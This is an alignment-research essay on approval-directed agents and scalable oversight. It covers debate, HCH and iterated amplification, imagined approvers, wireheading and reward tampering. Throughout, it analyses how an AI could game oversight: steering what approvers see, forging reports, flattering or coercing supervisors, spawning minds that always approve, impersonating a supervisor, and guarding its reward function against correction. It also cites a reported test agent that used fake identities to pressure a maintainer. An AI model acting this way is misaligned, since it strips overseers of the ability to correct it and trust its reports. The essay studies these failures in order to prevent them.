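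Much of the experimental work has tested debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. All five earlier experiments listed in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) tested it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes the findings as mixed, with promising results on a reading-comprehension dataset but limited benefits on a broader range of reasoning tasks. The paper proposes having judges criticise criticisms of an answer, which does not require anyone to solve every part of the problem.

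*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that having humans divide tasks is hard to extend to complex ones, and proposes training a stronger AI to split them into parts that a human-level AI can judge. This gives the stronger AI considerable influence over the verdict without altering any approver, because it chooses what the approvers see. Suppose it is trying to get the city to choose design A and asks the copies only about construction and disruption. Every copy can answer accurately, and A will still look cheaper.

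*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) has experts in different fields each rule out answers they know to be wrong, instead of splitting the task. The method can therefore work where no single expert could verify the whole answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that some tasks do not divide cleanly and that parts can lose the context they need. Eight years after the first experiments, it still treats as open the question of which tasks benefit from being divided.

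### Whether the tree has Hugh's authority

Suppose each copy were perfect and did what Hugh would do in an ordinary hour at his desk. If Hugh accepts every step and how the steps fit together, it seems inconsistent for him to reject the result, just as someone who accepts every entry in an account and the addition must accept the total. He can also question any copy whose answer looks odd. The case for these copies is stronger than the case for the simulated philosopher, because nobody in the tree has lived through anything strange enough to change their values.

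But the steps in a real decision are rarely as neutral as addition. In the transport example, the copy who estimates maintenance has to decide how much weight to give money the city will spend decades from now. If he counts it at half its face value, A costs 2.85 billion and B costs 2.95 billion, which reverses Hugh's choice. Hugh receives the two totals and may never learn that they depended on a moral judgement about future taxpayers, which a copy two levels down made without knowing it would decide the outcome.

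Nobody in the tree has lived through the whole deliberation. A person who changes her mind after long thought can usually explain what persuaded her, but Hugh may only be able to say that he trusts his copies. Heads of large organisations approve reports on similar terms, so the tree's verdict still has some authority, but Hugh has reason to treat it as advice from a competent staff, which he may overrule, rather than as his own considered view. Christiano has said that one can think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time if all goes well, and that nobody knows whether it will.

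Dividing the work may also fail to preserve the attitudes that make Hugh a good overseer, such as corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and keep people in control. *Prize for probable problems*, which reports the results of a contest for criticisms of the scheme, lists a $5,000 award to Wei Dai for a post and surrounding discussion about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. A copy who sees only a column of maintenance costs has little chance to notice that the plan would take power away from the city council.

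The link to Hugh is weaker still with trained models. The final agent learned from a team of earlier agents, which had learned from even earlier ones, and a model may have stood in for Hugh during most of the training. Small errors can accumulate at every stage. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses such schemes separately for outer alignment (whether the training target is good) and inner alignment (whether the trained model actually pursues it). Even if HCH were an excellent target, a model could give the tree's answers throughout training while pursuing something else, and Hugh's endorsement of the tree would not extend to that model.

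### Mistakes that the copies share

People often trust a large group of judges because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose 1,000 judges vote on whether a plan is safe, and each is wrong about 5% of plans. If their errors are independent, about 50 judges will be wrong about a typical plan, and the chance that a majority will be wrong is less than 1 in 10^360.

If the judges are identical copies who read the same description in the same state of mind, they are all right or all wrong together. The majority of the 1,000 is then wrong on 5% of plans, as often as a single judge. Real copies would probably fall between this case and full independence. If a shared blind spot makes all of them wrong on 4% of plans, and independent slips account for the rest of each judge's errors, the vote removes the slips but not the 4%, and adding more copies would not change that.

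Another difficulty with a tree that divides the work is that one mistake can spoil the answer. Suppose all thirteen people in the transport example must do their part correctly, and each has an independent 5% chance of making a mistake. The chance that they all succeed is 0.95^13, or about 51%. Giving each part to 1,000 judges with independent errors would almost eliminate the problem, but giving each part to 1,000 identical copies would leave the chance at 51%. Hugh may catch some mistakes when he combines the answers, but he is least likely to catch the ones he would have made himself.

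The designers can vary the wording of the questions or give copies different background reading. This should make the copies' careless mistakes more independent, but it will do little about a prejudice that Hugh has had since childhood. Judges with different backgrounds would be a better check on one another, so their agreement would be stronger evidence. But they would no longer be copies of Hugh, and they would have a weaker claim to speak for him.

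### Yudkowsky's criticism and Christiano's replies

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI alignment, published a long criticism of the scheme, with Christiano's replies inserted in the text. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticizing his own misunderstanding of the scheme.

His first objection was that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man in a room who knows no Chinese produces a conversation in Chinese by following written rules for handling symbols. The man could not use that conversation to order the food he likes. Similarly, decent copies who each handle a fragment could together run a calculation that none of them understands, and their decency would have no effect on it. Christiano replied that he was not assuming that a system of good parts is always good. He thought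 that dangerous aims come from specific kinds of optimisation. He planned to start with weak agents that do no optimisation of those kinds, and to combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it.

Yudkowsky doubted that such a combination could achieve much. He imagined copies who exist for one day each, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He could not see how they would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus to understand, except by carrying out, step by step, a program they did not understand. He allowed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things, but as he understood the scheme, each copy could run for only a day because training required so many examples. Christiano thought they disagreed about how far intellectual work can be divided, and he hoped to settle the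 question with experiments on simpler tasks.

Yudkowsky also warned that the copies might collectively build a search for whatever wins their approval, and that this search would be cleverer than they are and learn to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this would leave the scheme with the problem it started with. The tree of copies therefore does not remove the incentive to win approval illegitimately.

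Yudkowsky found the idea of exact imitation exciting. Suppose designers reward an AI for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can check that the program solves the cube but cannot easily check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would add nothing that she would not add, but an imitation that is only good enough to fool an inspector might. And an AI that could imitate a person exactly would need all her abilities on top of its own, so the designers would have to control a dangerously powerful AI before the scheme could begin.

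Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible but said he did not depend on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer could examine a weaker agent's internal workings, and that better training methods could prevent rare but disastrous failures. The imitations would then make many mistakes without becoming dangerous. He considered both problems hard and unsolved, but thought rival approaches faced them too. Yudkowsky still doubted that the scheme could work for anyone who did not already have an aligned superintelligence, though he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

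Christiano's reply is reasonable as a research plan, but it changes the reason for trusting the tree. If the copies are imperfect, Hugh cannot accept their verdict just because they are copies of him. He has to rely on the inspection that found them harmless, and someone competent has to carry out that inspection.

### Byrnes's case against the algorithms

Byrnes expects AIs built this way to be too weak to matter much. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he compares them to internet search engines, which are part of the background to the problem of superintelligence but neither cause nor solve it.

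Byrnes gives part of his reasoning in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. A person's brain changes as she studies a new subject, and a model trained to imitate her would have to reproduce the effects of those changes while its own weights, the internal numbers set by training, stayed fixed. In the discussion of that post, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that it could not develop the subject further, whereas a human with the same books would manage it in weeks or months. Each concept depends on earlier ones, and the model would have to make sense of all of them again, in a limited number of steps, every time it produced a word. Byrnes says nobody has run this experiment.

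A commenter replied that a model can write explanations for itself and read them back, which removes the fixed limit on the number of steps, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write more useful ones. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this. Byrnes answered that such notes only add pages to a textbook that the model cannot understand.

This argument applies less directly to iterated amplification than to a model trained once, because every round of distillation changes the weights. Byrnes says that if a similar proposal worked, the learning would come from the code that keeps retraining the model, not from imitation. Iterated amplification could still succeed if a team of fixed models sometimes produced an idea new enough to be worth distilling. A commenter on his other post thought it suggestive that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI language model, had probably solved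 an open mathematical problem. That counts against any claim that language models can only repeat known results, but Byrnes doubts that they can invent and use new concepts, and a model can solve a hard problem with existing ones.

Byrnes still wants approval-directed agents, but instead of the tree, he draws on the pride people take in doing what someone they admire would want them to do.

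## The view that an imagined person inside the agent can guide it

Someone tempted to lie may tell the truth because she imagines a friend being ashamed of her, even though the friend would never have found out. On this view, an AGI could likewise carry a model of a decent person and consult it about each plan it considered. The model would not need centuries of reflection or a tree of helpers, because its main job would be to object before the agent acted.

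### Judging a plan before it changes the judge

An agent wireheads when it gets a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes the basic case, in which a reinforcement learner has an incentive to tamper with the sensor that delivers its reward. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Abram Demski, 2018) separates an easy version of the problem from a hard one.

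The easy version concerns an agent with a utility function U, a piece of software that gives each outcome a number. Call the function U₀ as it stands while the agent is choosing, and U₁ as it will stand after the agent has carried out a plan p. An agent that tries to maximise its future score ranks plans by

score(p) = U₁(outcome of p)

If U counts the trees that the agent plants, the best plan is to edit U so that it returns a billion whatever happens. The remedy is to rank plans with the function the agent has now:

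score(p) = U₀(outcome of p)

Editing the function plants no trees, so U₀ assigns that plan a zero. Demski calls an agent that judges plans this way an observation-utility agent and credits the idea to earlier work by Daniel Dewey. Byrnes gives an example in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023). If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved the moon would not make himself believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to his ceiling. He would judge the plan to change his belief by what he values now, and that plan does nothing for the moon. A reader remarked that humans fail to judge such plans this way all the time.

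In the hard version, a person does the scoring. Let H₀ be her judgement now and H₁ her judgement after the plan. An agent that maximises her evaluation ranks plans by

score(p) = H₁(what she sees after p)

It can raise this score by changing her or by controlling what she sees. An approval-directed agent instead uses

score(p) = H₀(p)

The imagined person judges the plan itself, including any step that would change or deceive her. Suppose an AGI's experiment has failed, and she would give an honest report 4 out of 10 and a convincing forgery 9. An agent that maximises her later evaluation forges the report. But she would give the plan to forge the report 0, so an approval-directed agent tells her the truth.

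No person could read all of an AGI's plans, so a learned model of the human, M₀, has to replace the human, H₀. Demski left open how anyone could trust that model and how such an agent could compete with one that is free to plan ahead.

### Alex and Hugh

Byrnes thinks ordinary pride shows this arrangement working in a capable mind. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he describes Alex, who takes pride in being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty and is named after Christiano's overseer. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking the real Hugh into thinking him honest. But the Hugh in Alex's head knows about the trick as soon as Alex thinks of it, and he is appalled. Through what Byrnes calls Approval Reward, that imagined reaction makes the plan feel bad, and Alex drops it.

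Here, the simulated approver protects the real one. Alex's simulated Hugh refuses something that the real Hugh would have applauded, whereas the AGI in the opening company example used a simulated supervisor to get around a refusal.

The imagined Hugh need not resemble the real one. Byrnes notes that Alex only has to believe that Hugh cares about honesty, and the real Hugh may be a liar. Alex also doesn't always do what the imagined Hugh would want, since other considerations can outweigh it. But Byrnes thinks that people sometimes act on their self-image when they are confident that nobody will find out, or even when they are confident that the people they care about most will despise them for it. He suggests that Alex might stand for an AGI, Hugh for its supervisor, and honesty for a broader set of traits that includes loyalty and obedience.

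Everyday experience supports the claim that such motives exist, but it is much weaker evidence that they would hold in an agent far more powerful than the people around it. A commenter suspected that Alex's pride is a stand-in for long-term cooperation, since Hugh would turn against him if the truth came out. If so, an AGI that could rule out discovery would have no reason to be honest.

Byrnes discusses this worry in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, through an argument between an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. He pictures this because getting caught is at least faintly plausible, but a superintelligence could find lies that it had no plausible chance of being caught telling. The pessimist adds that people start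 to behave strangely or badly when they lack company or have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble.

When Byrnes looked more closely at his own motives, he noticed that he dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind. Yet he feels little discomfort about annoying people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident that he is right. He infers that he is protecting his self-image as honest and correct more than his reputation. He concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only in a certain kind of setup. The evidence is weak because it comes from the introspection of one man who describes himself as more scrupulous than average.

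### When the imagined Hugh is wrong

A learned model of Hugh could differ from him in ways that more data would not reveal. Demski illustrates this with a system that learns from labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. If the system judges by camera images, it can satisfy its goal by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The programmers can prevent this by having the system learn a physical model of the world and defining the goal in terms of that model, in which a video is not a bridge. But because people supplied the labels, the rule "whatever people labelled as bridge-building for this system" will always fit the examples at least as well as the rule the programmers had in mind. More examples cannot rule it out, because an example that contradicted it would have to be labelled both a bridge and not a bridge.

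A model trained on Hugh's ratings would have the same weakness. It could learn the rule "plans Hugh approves of" or the rule "plans that end with a high rating on file". Both fit the ratings equally well where he rated carefully, but the second fits better where he misread a plan. If an AGI learned the second rule, its imagined Hugh would not object to forged ratings. Demski suggests asking people about made-up cases in worlds where nobody is evaluating anything. Hugh could say whether he would approve of a lie that never led to a rating, and his answer would be evidence against the second rule. But for this to work in general, the programmers would need to explain the AGI's concepts in terms people understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in itself.

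Another difficulty is that a faithful model of Hugh would not understand an AGI's ideas about futuristic nanotechnology. One commenter proposed rewarding the AGI for explanations that the simulated human could follow well enough to rerun the experiments. The commenter reasoned that the AGI must have built its strange concepts out of other ones, some of which should be closer to what Hugh knows. If the concept turned out to be nonsense, Hugh should reject the plan.

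Byrnes answers instead that imagined approvers do not have to supervise the work. A string theorist might take pride in behaving as Jesus or a cartoon character would want, although neither could evaluate string theory. An AGI's imagined Hugh could likewise ignore the physics and object only when the AGI proposed to hide a failed experiment. His ignorance would then matter less, but he would also be less useful, because he could object to lies and broken promises but not to an experiment that was dangerous for reasons the AGI had overlooked.

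Wei Dai, who had questioned Christiano's 2012 design, asked what would correct imagined approval once it had drifted from what is actually good. He also doubted that it drives much serious work, because he could think of nobody in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the imagined approval of fictional or historical characters. He thought people in those fields mostly wanted to impress other living people. Byrnes replied that he has no plan for aligning an AGI and is looking for mechanisms. He argued that if a few people sometimes do something, a brain can do it, and he can study how. He compared this to the Wright brothers, who learned from soaring birds but built a plane that did not look like a bird. This answers the objection that such motives are rare, but leaves Dai's question about correction open.

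Unlike Jesus or the cartoon character, a living Hugh can tell Alex when Alex has misunderstood him. A commenter suggested that the surrounding culture still limits what people imagine Jesus or the character approving of. If a Christian decides that Jesus would approve of fraud, other Christians will disagree. An AGI that thinks much faster than anyone can talk to it might go far wrong before it heard any such objection.

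The AGI might also start to flatter itself by changing its imagined Hugh. Byrnes's optimist says that nobody sets out to brainwash a cartoon character, since the character does not exist. The pessimist answers that some people write themselves into fan fiction and have their hero compliment them. The optimist replies only that this is very uncommon. But an AGI might be able to alter its imagined Hugh much more easily than a person can change a conscience. If the AGI scores plans with M₀, the present Hugh would judge any plan to replace him with a flatterer. An honest Hugh should reject such a plan, though a vainer one might not. Even an honest Hugh would have no chance to object to unplanned changes, such as those that come from learning.

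### Whether to keep teaching the stand-in

An AGI of the kind Byrnes studies has two learning processes, one that updates its beliefs and one that updates its desires. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates the difference with everyday cases. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone a new belief without changing her desires, whereas trying a new activity and finding it very pleasant makes her want to do it again. The imagined Hugh depends on both processes, because beliefs determine what he is like and learned reactions determine which plans feel shameful in his presence. Byrnes's "visceral reaction updating dilemma" is about whether programmers should ever stop those reactions from changing.

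If the reactions keep changing, they fit the reward signal more and more closely, including its errors. Suppose Hugh starts receiving reports on technology that he cannot follow, and he praises the ones that sound confident. The AGI gradually learns to feel proud of sounding confident. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it.

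If the programmers freeze the reactions, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing while the reactions stay the same. For example, its shame about lying might have formed in response to false sentences. Years later, it might deceive people by choosing which of a million true facts each of them sees. It would feel no shame about this, though the real Hugh would have condemned it as soon as someone explained it to him.

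Byrnes describes something in between, which he thinks human compassion already uses. In his thought experiment, an all-powerful being called Omega offers a person a different deal each day. On the first day, pressing a button puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and protects 100,000 people from HIV, and the person presses it. By the tenth day, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get the person's spouse a small bubble tea. The person refuses, even though nobody would ever know. But an AGI rewarded only for outward results would learn from every undetected misdeed that misdeeds are rewarded.

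Byrnes's explanation is that the brain has a learned detector for other people. It learns when faces, voices or similar cues show that somebody is present. When nobody is there, it still responds to thoughts about people but stops learning, so people do not unlearn compassion in private. Programmers could apply the same rule to the AGI, letting it revise its reactions to the imagined Hugh only when the real Hugh is present. This would stop it from learning from flattering scenes it made up, but would not help if the real Hugh was present and had been fooled.

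He has since become less confident in this idea. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that pausing updates does not by itself produce kindness and tends to produce things like phobias. The important factor in the Omega case is that the person's reward depends on whether they believe the aliens are happy.

Byrnes finds both sides of the dilemma intuitively unacceptable. If he had to choose, he would mostly let the updates continue, because people already live that way. He hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cares about, just as he avoids cigarettes so that he never starts wanting them. But this helps only if the imagined Hugh is still sound when the AGI starts protecting him, because the AGI would be just as careful to protect a Hugh who had already learned to love confident reports.

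### Admiring a person or loving the truth

The story of Alex assumes that admiring an honest person makes someone honest. Byrnes doubts this would happen in an AGI, and explains why by describing two ways Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities think knowing about wine is wonderful, so he learns about it and feels proud. On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out enjoying wine intensely, and this enjoyment gradually becomes part of how he sees himself.

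If an AGI on the person-first route learned to be honest before it learned to seem honest, the programmers could freeze its desires before it discovered sneakier ways to win approval. Byrnes thinks it will probably learn to seem honest first, because the impression it makes affects how Hugh reacts in the next few seconds.

An imagined Hugh is useful only if he reacts to the plan, as the approval formula H₀(p) requires. But the real Hugh usually sees results, so his recorded reactions are examples of the other formula, H₁. An AGI that learned only from them might imagine a Hugh who is content with any lie he would not detect. The Hugh in Alex's head is appalled because Alex imagines him knowing everything that Alex knows, and the designers would have to make sure that the AGI imagined Hugh with all of its own knowledge too.

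Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route, and would start with an innate dislike of confusion. This dislike alone would not make the AGI safe, since any agent with goals has reason to avoid confusion. But Byrnes thinks it can grow into pride in being honest with other people, which is how he explains his own scrupulousness.

He suggests two ways this could happen. Someone who loves wine tends to admire other people who love it, and then enjoys imagining their approval. Alternatively, Bob's delight may affect how he imagines other people see him. Byrnes is still unsure about this second mechanism, but he hopes it does not depend on a false belief that everyone shares Bob's tastes, because a clever AGI would soon correct that belief.

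Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change them. It would work out what people could do about the danger from superintelligent AI, tell them their options, and keep arguing even when they would rather drop the subject. This is currently his favourite plan, though he also says he hates it and expects it to fail. People might not believe the AGI even if it was right. He admits that anyone who understood algorithms but not humans would find the design crazy and convoluted.

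The desire-first route also gives the designers less say over who the approvers are. On the person-first route they choose Hugh, but an AGI that came to admire whoever shared its enthusiasms would in effect choose its own approvers, and the closest match might be other AIs. One commenter raised a similar possibility, in which an AI seeks the approval of a group of AIs like itself and its values drift along with the group's.

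### A check on plans

Even a good imagined Hugh can do harm if the AGI's goal is to please him. Suppose M₀ agrees with the real Hugh about almost everything but gives top marks to one terrible plan in every 100,000. Someone who considers five plans has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of meeting such a plan. An AGI that searches ten million plans for the highest mark will find about a hundred such plans and will probably choose one, without tampering with the model or deceiving anybody. In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski concludes more generally that an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimise, and must be quite close to the real one first.

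Scoring single actions leaves fewer options to search, but a long message to Hugh could count as one action, and the number of possible messages is enormous.

Alex uses his imagined Hugh differently. He has his own reasons for what he does, he thinks of a few ways to do it, and Hugh's imagined dismay counts against some of them. An AGI could work like this if it chose plans for other reasons and dropped any that M₀ scored below some threshold. The model's mistakes would then matter only when the AGI happened to consider a plan that M₀ scored wrongly.

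This protection weakens if the AGI badly wants something that the imagined Hugh forbids, because it will look for the nearest plan he doesn't forbid. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an AGI that wants everyone to feel bliss and also wants to respect social norms. It might gradually shift the norms until they allowed it to drug everyone, without breaking any along the way. The optimist replies that an AGI that cared about norms would notice that it was shifting them and object to that too. Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible but not inevitable, and that the outcome depends on the balance between the AGI's motives, which nobody yet knows how to set.

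The optimist's reply works only if the AGI cares about honesty and the norms themselves, not just about passing the check. Suppose the AGI finds a dishonest plan that its imagined Hugh would mistakenly give full marks. An AGI that wants to be honest will treat the mark as a mistake and reject the plan, whereas one that wants the mark will carry it out.

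## The view that only people the agent did not make should count

On this view, an AGI's approvers must be people whose existence and selection it did not control. An agent that wants high approval can look for a plan that its approver will misjudge, but it can also look for a more generous approver. If it could create or choose its own approvers, their approval would be as uninformative as the exam results of a student who appointed her own examiners. The view rules out simulated supervisors that the AGI runs for itself, and it casts doubt on any imagined person inside the agent that the agent can rewrite.

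### What an approval is evidence of

Suppose a supervisor approves 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, and half of the plans she sees are good. When she approves a plan, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 67%. If five such supervisors judge independently and all approve, the chance rises to 97%. A mind built to approve everything approves good and bad plans equally often, so the chance stays at 50% whether one such mind approves or a thousand do.

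The agent can get the same result without building anybody. Suppose it asks 1,000 people who judge as well as the supervisors do about a plan, then appoints a panel of five who approved. About 400 of the 1,000 will approve even a bad plan, so the agent can always fill the panel. Every member has given an honest opinion, but their unanimous approval is no evidence that the plan is good.

Approval becomes worthless when people get to be approvers because of what they would approve, not whenever the agent has any influence over who gives it. If an AGI's medicine saves 1,000 lives and the AGI did not choose the patients for their opinions, those people can judge its plans as well as anyone, unless gratitude makes them lenient. Defenders of the view can answer that outsiders may be unable to tell the difference. An AGI that can predict everyone's opinions could find an innocent reason for saving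 the people who like it, so a strict rule is safer than judging each case.

### Flatterers and chosen friends

People cannot run minds made to order, but powerful people can choose whom to keep near them. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward helps explain why they surround themselves with flatterers, who are pleasant to have around. Their subordinates also want an important person's approval especially badly, so even frank ones drift towards flattery. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent-minded, but the few times he has talked to famous people he admired, he felt an unusually strong urge to please them right away.

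If a law stopped a ruler from dismissing his ministers, he could no longer select them by dismissal, but they could still learn to flatter him. The designers of an AGI face both problems, and fixing one may not fix the other.

People also choose their approvers, though on a smaller scale. If someone's friends disapprove of her interests, talking to them about those interests becomes unpleasant, so she stops. She may eventually lose touch with them and make new friends who approve of her interests, without deciding to get rid of her critics. An AGI that learned from approval might similarly drift towards the people who praised it. Leaving disapproving friends is sometimes wise, for example when they despise her for being honest. But in that case she has her own reasons for thinking honesty is good, and the approval of friends she chose for agreeing with her gives her no further reason to think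 so.

### A thousand extra minds

Suppose five supervisors each independently approve an agent's plan with probability 0.6, and the agent can also run 1,000 minds that always approve. If the agent's reward is the number of approvals, its expected reward is 5 × 0.6 = 3 without the extra minds and 3 + 1,000 = 1,003 with them.

Averaging may seem to solve the problem, since a bigger crowd no longer means a bigger total. But if the agent adds k minds, the expected average is

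(3 + k) / (5 + k)

which rises from 0.6 towards 1 as k grows. With 1,000 minds it is about 0.998. Other ways of combining the approvals give different results:

| Extra minds | Expected approvals | Expected average | Chance of a majority | Chance of unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.60 | 68% | 8% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.67 | 68% | 8% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.80 | 99% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1,003 | 0.998 | 100% | 8% |

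Six extra approving minds guarantee a majority even if all five supervisors refuse. Consulting more real people only increases the number of minds the agent must add. To raise average approval from 0.6 to 0.8, it must add as many approving minds as there are real approvers, whether that means five or eight billion, and software is easy to copy. Extra minds are useless to the agent only if approval must be unanimous.

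Economists have studied a similar problem in online voting, where organisers cannot easily verify who the voters are. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) examines voting rules for this setting. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter gains by casting the same vote again under other names. It satisfies participation if no voter is worse off for having voted. Under a rule with both properties, a second identical ballot can neither help nor hurt the voter who casts it, so it must leave the result unchanged. The result can therefore depend on which opinions are present, but not on how many people hold each one.

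This is a severe restriction. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if voters may rank the options in any order, no such rule can also treat all the options alike. Requiring unanimity satisfies both properties only because it favours rejection, which the designers of an AGI might welcome. Rules that use chance do little better. In 2008, Vincent Conitzer identified the ones that treat voters alike and options alike, never leave anyone worse off for voting, and resist voters who cast extra ballots of any kind. For a choice between approving and rejecting, the most responsive of these rules follows a unanimous vote and otherwise tosses a coin. The five supervisors in the example would disagree about 91% of the time, so most decisions would depend on a coin toss.

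These results concern people who already have a vote and want more, not an AGI that has no vote of its own. Suppose a plan goes ahead if anybody approves it. This rule is false-name-proof, because someone who has approved once gains nothing by approving again. But if all five of the AGI's supervisors refuse, it can still get the plan approved by creating one mind that approves it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how a test agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer to approve its malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

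Requiring unanimity also creates problems. Anyone who can add a mind that always refuses can stop the AGI from doing anything. Each real supervisor also gets a veto and can bargain with it. *Social drives 1* points out that people can manipulate someone who cares about their feelings by putting on an act, and Byrnes adds that this applies to approval too. For example, a supervisor could pretend to dislike every plan until the AGI did her a favour.

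### A fixed list

The designers could instead name the five supervisors and ignore everybody else. This works well if the reward is the number of approvals, because the agent can no longer gain 1,000 approvals by running minds. It can gain at most 2 by changing the supervisors, since five people can give at most five approvals.

The list achieves much less if the reward is the average. The 1,000 minds would have raised the average by 0.398, and the list removes that incentive. But the AGI can still raise the average by 0.4 if it turns all five supervisors into people who always approve. It could do this through excellent work, but flattery, threats or drugs would earn it the same reward.

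The list still has some value in that case, because it is harder to change five real people than to fill a server with new approvers. The five may notice what the AGI is doing and resist, and their colleagues and families may notice too. How much this helps depends on how much more capable the AGI is than the people watching it.

If approvers are listed by name, an impostor can also pose as one of them. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of someone who wants to follow a particular public figure's views on a platform like X. If the public figure has no account there, another user can open one in her name and exploit her influence. An AGI could similarly impersonate a supervisor who is ill or travelling.

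### Tracing the incentive

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) offers a general way to find such incentives using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else that matters. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can and doing so would increase its reward. It can therefore have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward.

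With five supervisors and no fixed list, there are at least three such paths:

- action → who the approvers are → approvals → reward
- action → the approvers' state of mind → approvals → reward
- action → results of the work → the approvers' state of mind → approvals → reward

The designers want the agent to earn its reward through the results of its work. A fixed list of approvers prevents the agent's actions from affecting who the approvers are. Preventing those actions from directly affecting what the approvers think is much harder, because good work also has to change what they think before they can approve of it.

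This kind of diagram can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. If all five supervisors were immune to flattery, the diagram would still have an arrow from the agent's action to their state of mind, even though the agent would gain nothing by flattering them.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. On two other squares, the agent can switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both values to +1 and collect everything.

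### Designs that remove the incentive

One remedy, used by observation-utility agents, is to judge future outcomes by the present reward function. Everitt and colleagues show that this leaves open whether the agent takes into account that a changed function would change its later behaviour. If it does, it has a reason to protect the function it has now. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An AGI of this kind whose function contained the five supervisors' present opinions would try to stop anyone from updating those opinions, even if the supervisors had good reasons to change their minds.

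The designers can instead make the agent plan as though its current reward function would govern all its later choices. It then has no reason to protect or alter the function. On the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it ends up gathering diamonds. This result depends on several assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the function, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it would cooperate. The agent also does nothing to protect its reward function, or the list of approvers inside it, from accidents.

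This remedy has a larger gap when applied to approval. It stops the agent from wanting to rewrite the function, but if the present function only counts approvals, the agent can still score well by creating a thousand minds that readily approve. The function has to refer to what particular people want rather than the number of approvals.

In a design called direct learning, the agent aims at what the user really wants and treats feedback only as evidence about it. Under similar assumptions, the feedback can affect the agent's reward only by informing its later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. On the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that she wants diamonds and gathers them. It ignores any other source that it knows is unreliable. An AGI built this way would gain nothing from minds that it knew would approve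 of everything.

But the designers have to specify how feedback relates to what people want. The agent never directly observes what people want, so it cannot learn this relationship from its data. If the designers told it to treat any humanlike mind's approval as good evidence, it might run a thousand simulated supervisors in good faith and believe them all. It might also go too far to get evidence, like the agent Everitt and colleagues mention that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. And it will ignore any genuine correction that it misjudges as uninformative.

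Another design uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. On the grid, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the function to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. In the example of the five supervisors, the harmless policy would create no extra minds and flatter nobody. The agent cannot change what would have happened under that policy, so it gains nothing by actually creating minds or flattering anyone.

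The weakness is that the agent may also ignore real changes of mind that it helped to cause. Suppose an AGI invents a new kind of entertainment, and after a year the supervisors decide that it is bad for their children. Under the harmless policy they would never have seen the entertainment and might never have formed this opinion, so the AGI might carry on. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the way it learns its goal. If the learning causes trouble, the user can then switch to a simpler method and the agent will not try to prevent it.

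These results do not address inner alignment or how to specify a good reward. The grid example also shows how ideal agents behave, and Everitt and colleagues left turning the designs into practical algorithms and testing them to later work. Still, they had good reason to look for designs that remove the incentive, because they expected a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most attempts to isolate or encrypt its reward.

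### Recognising a real person

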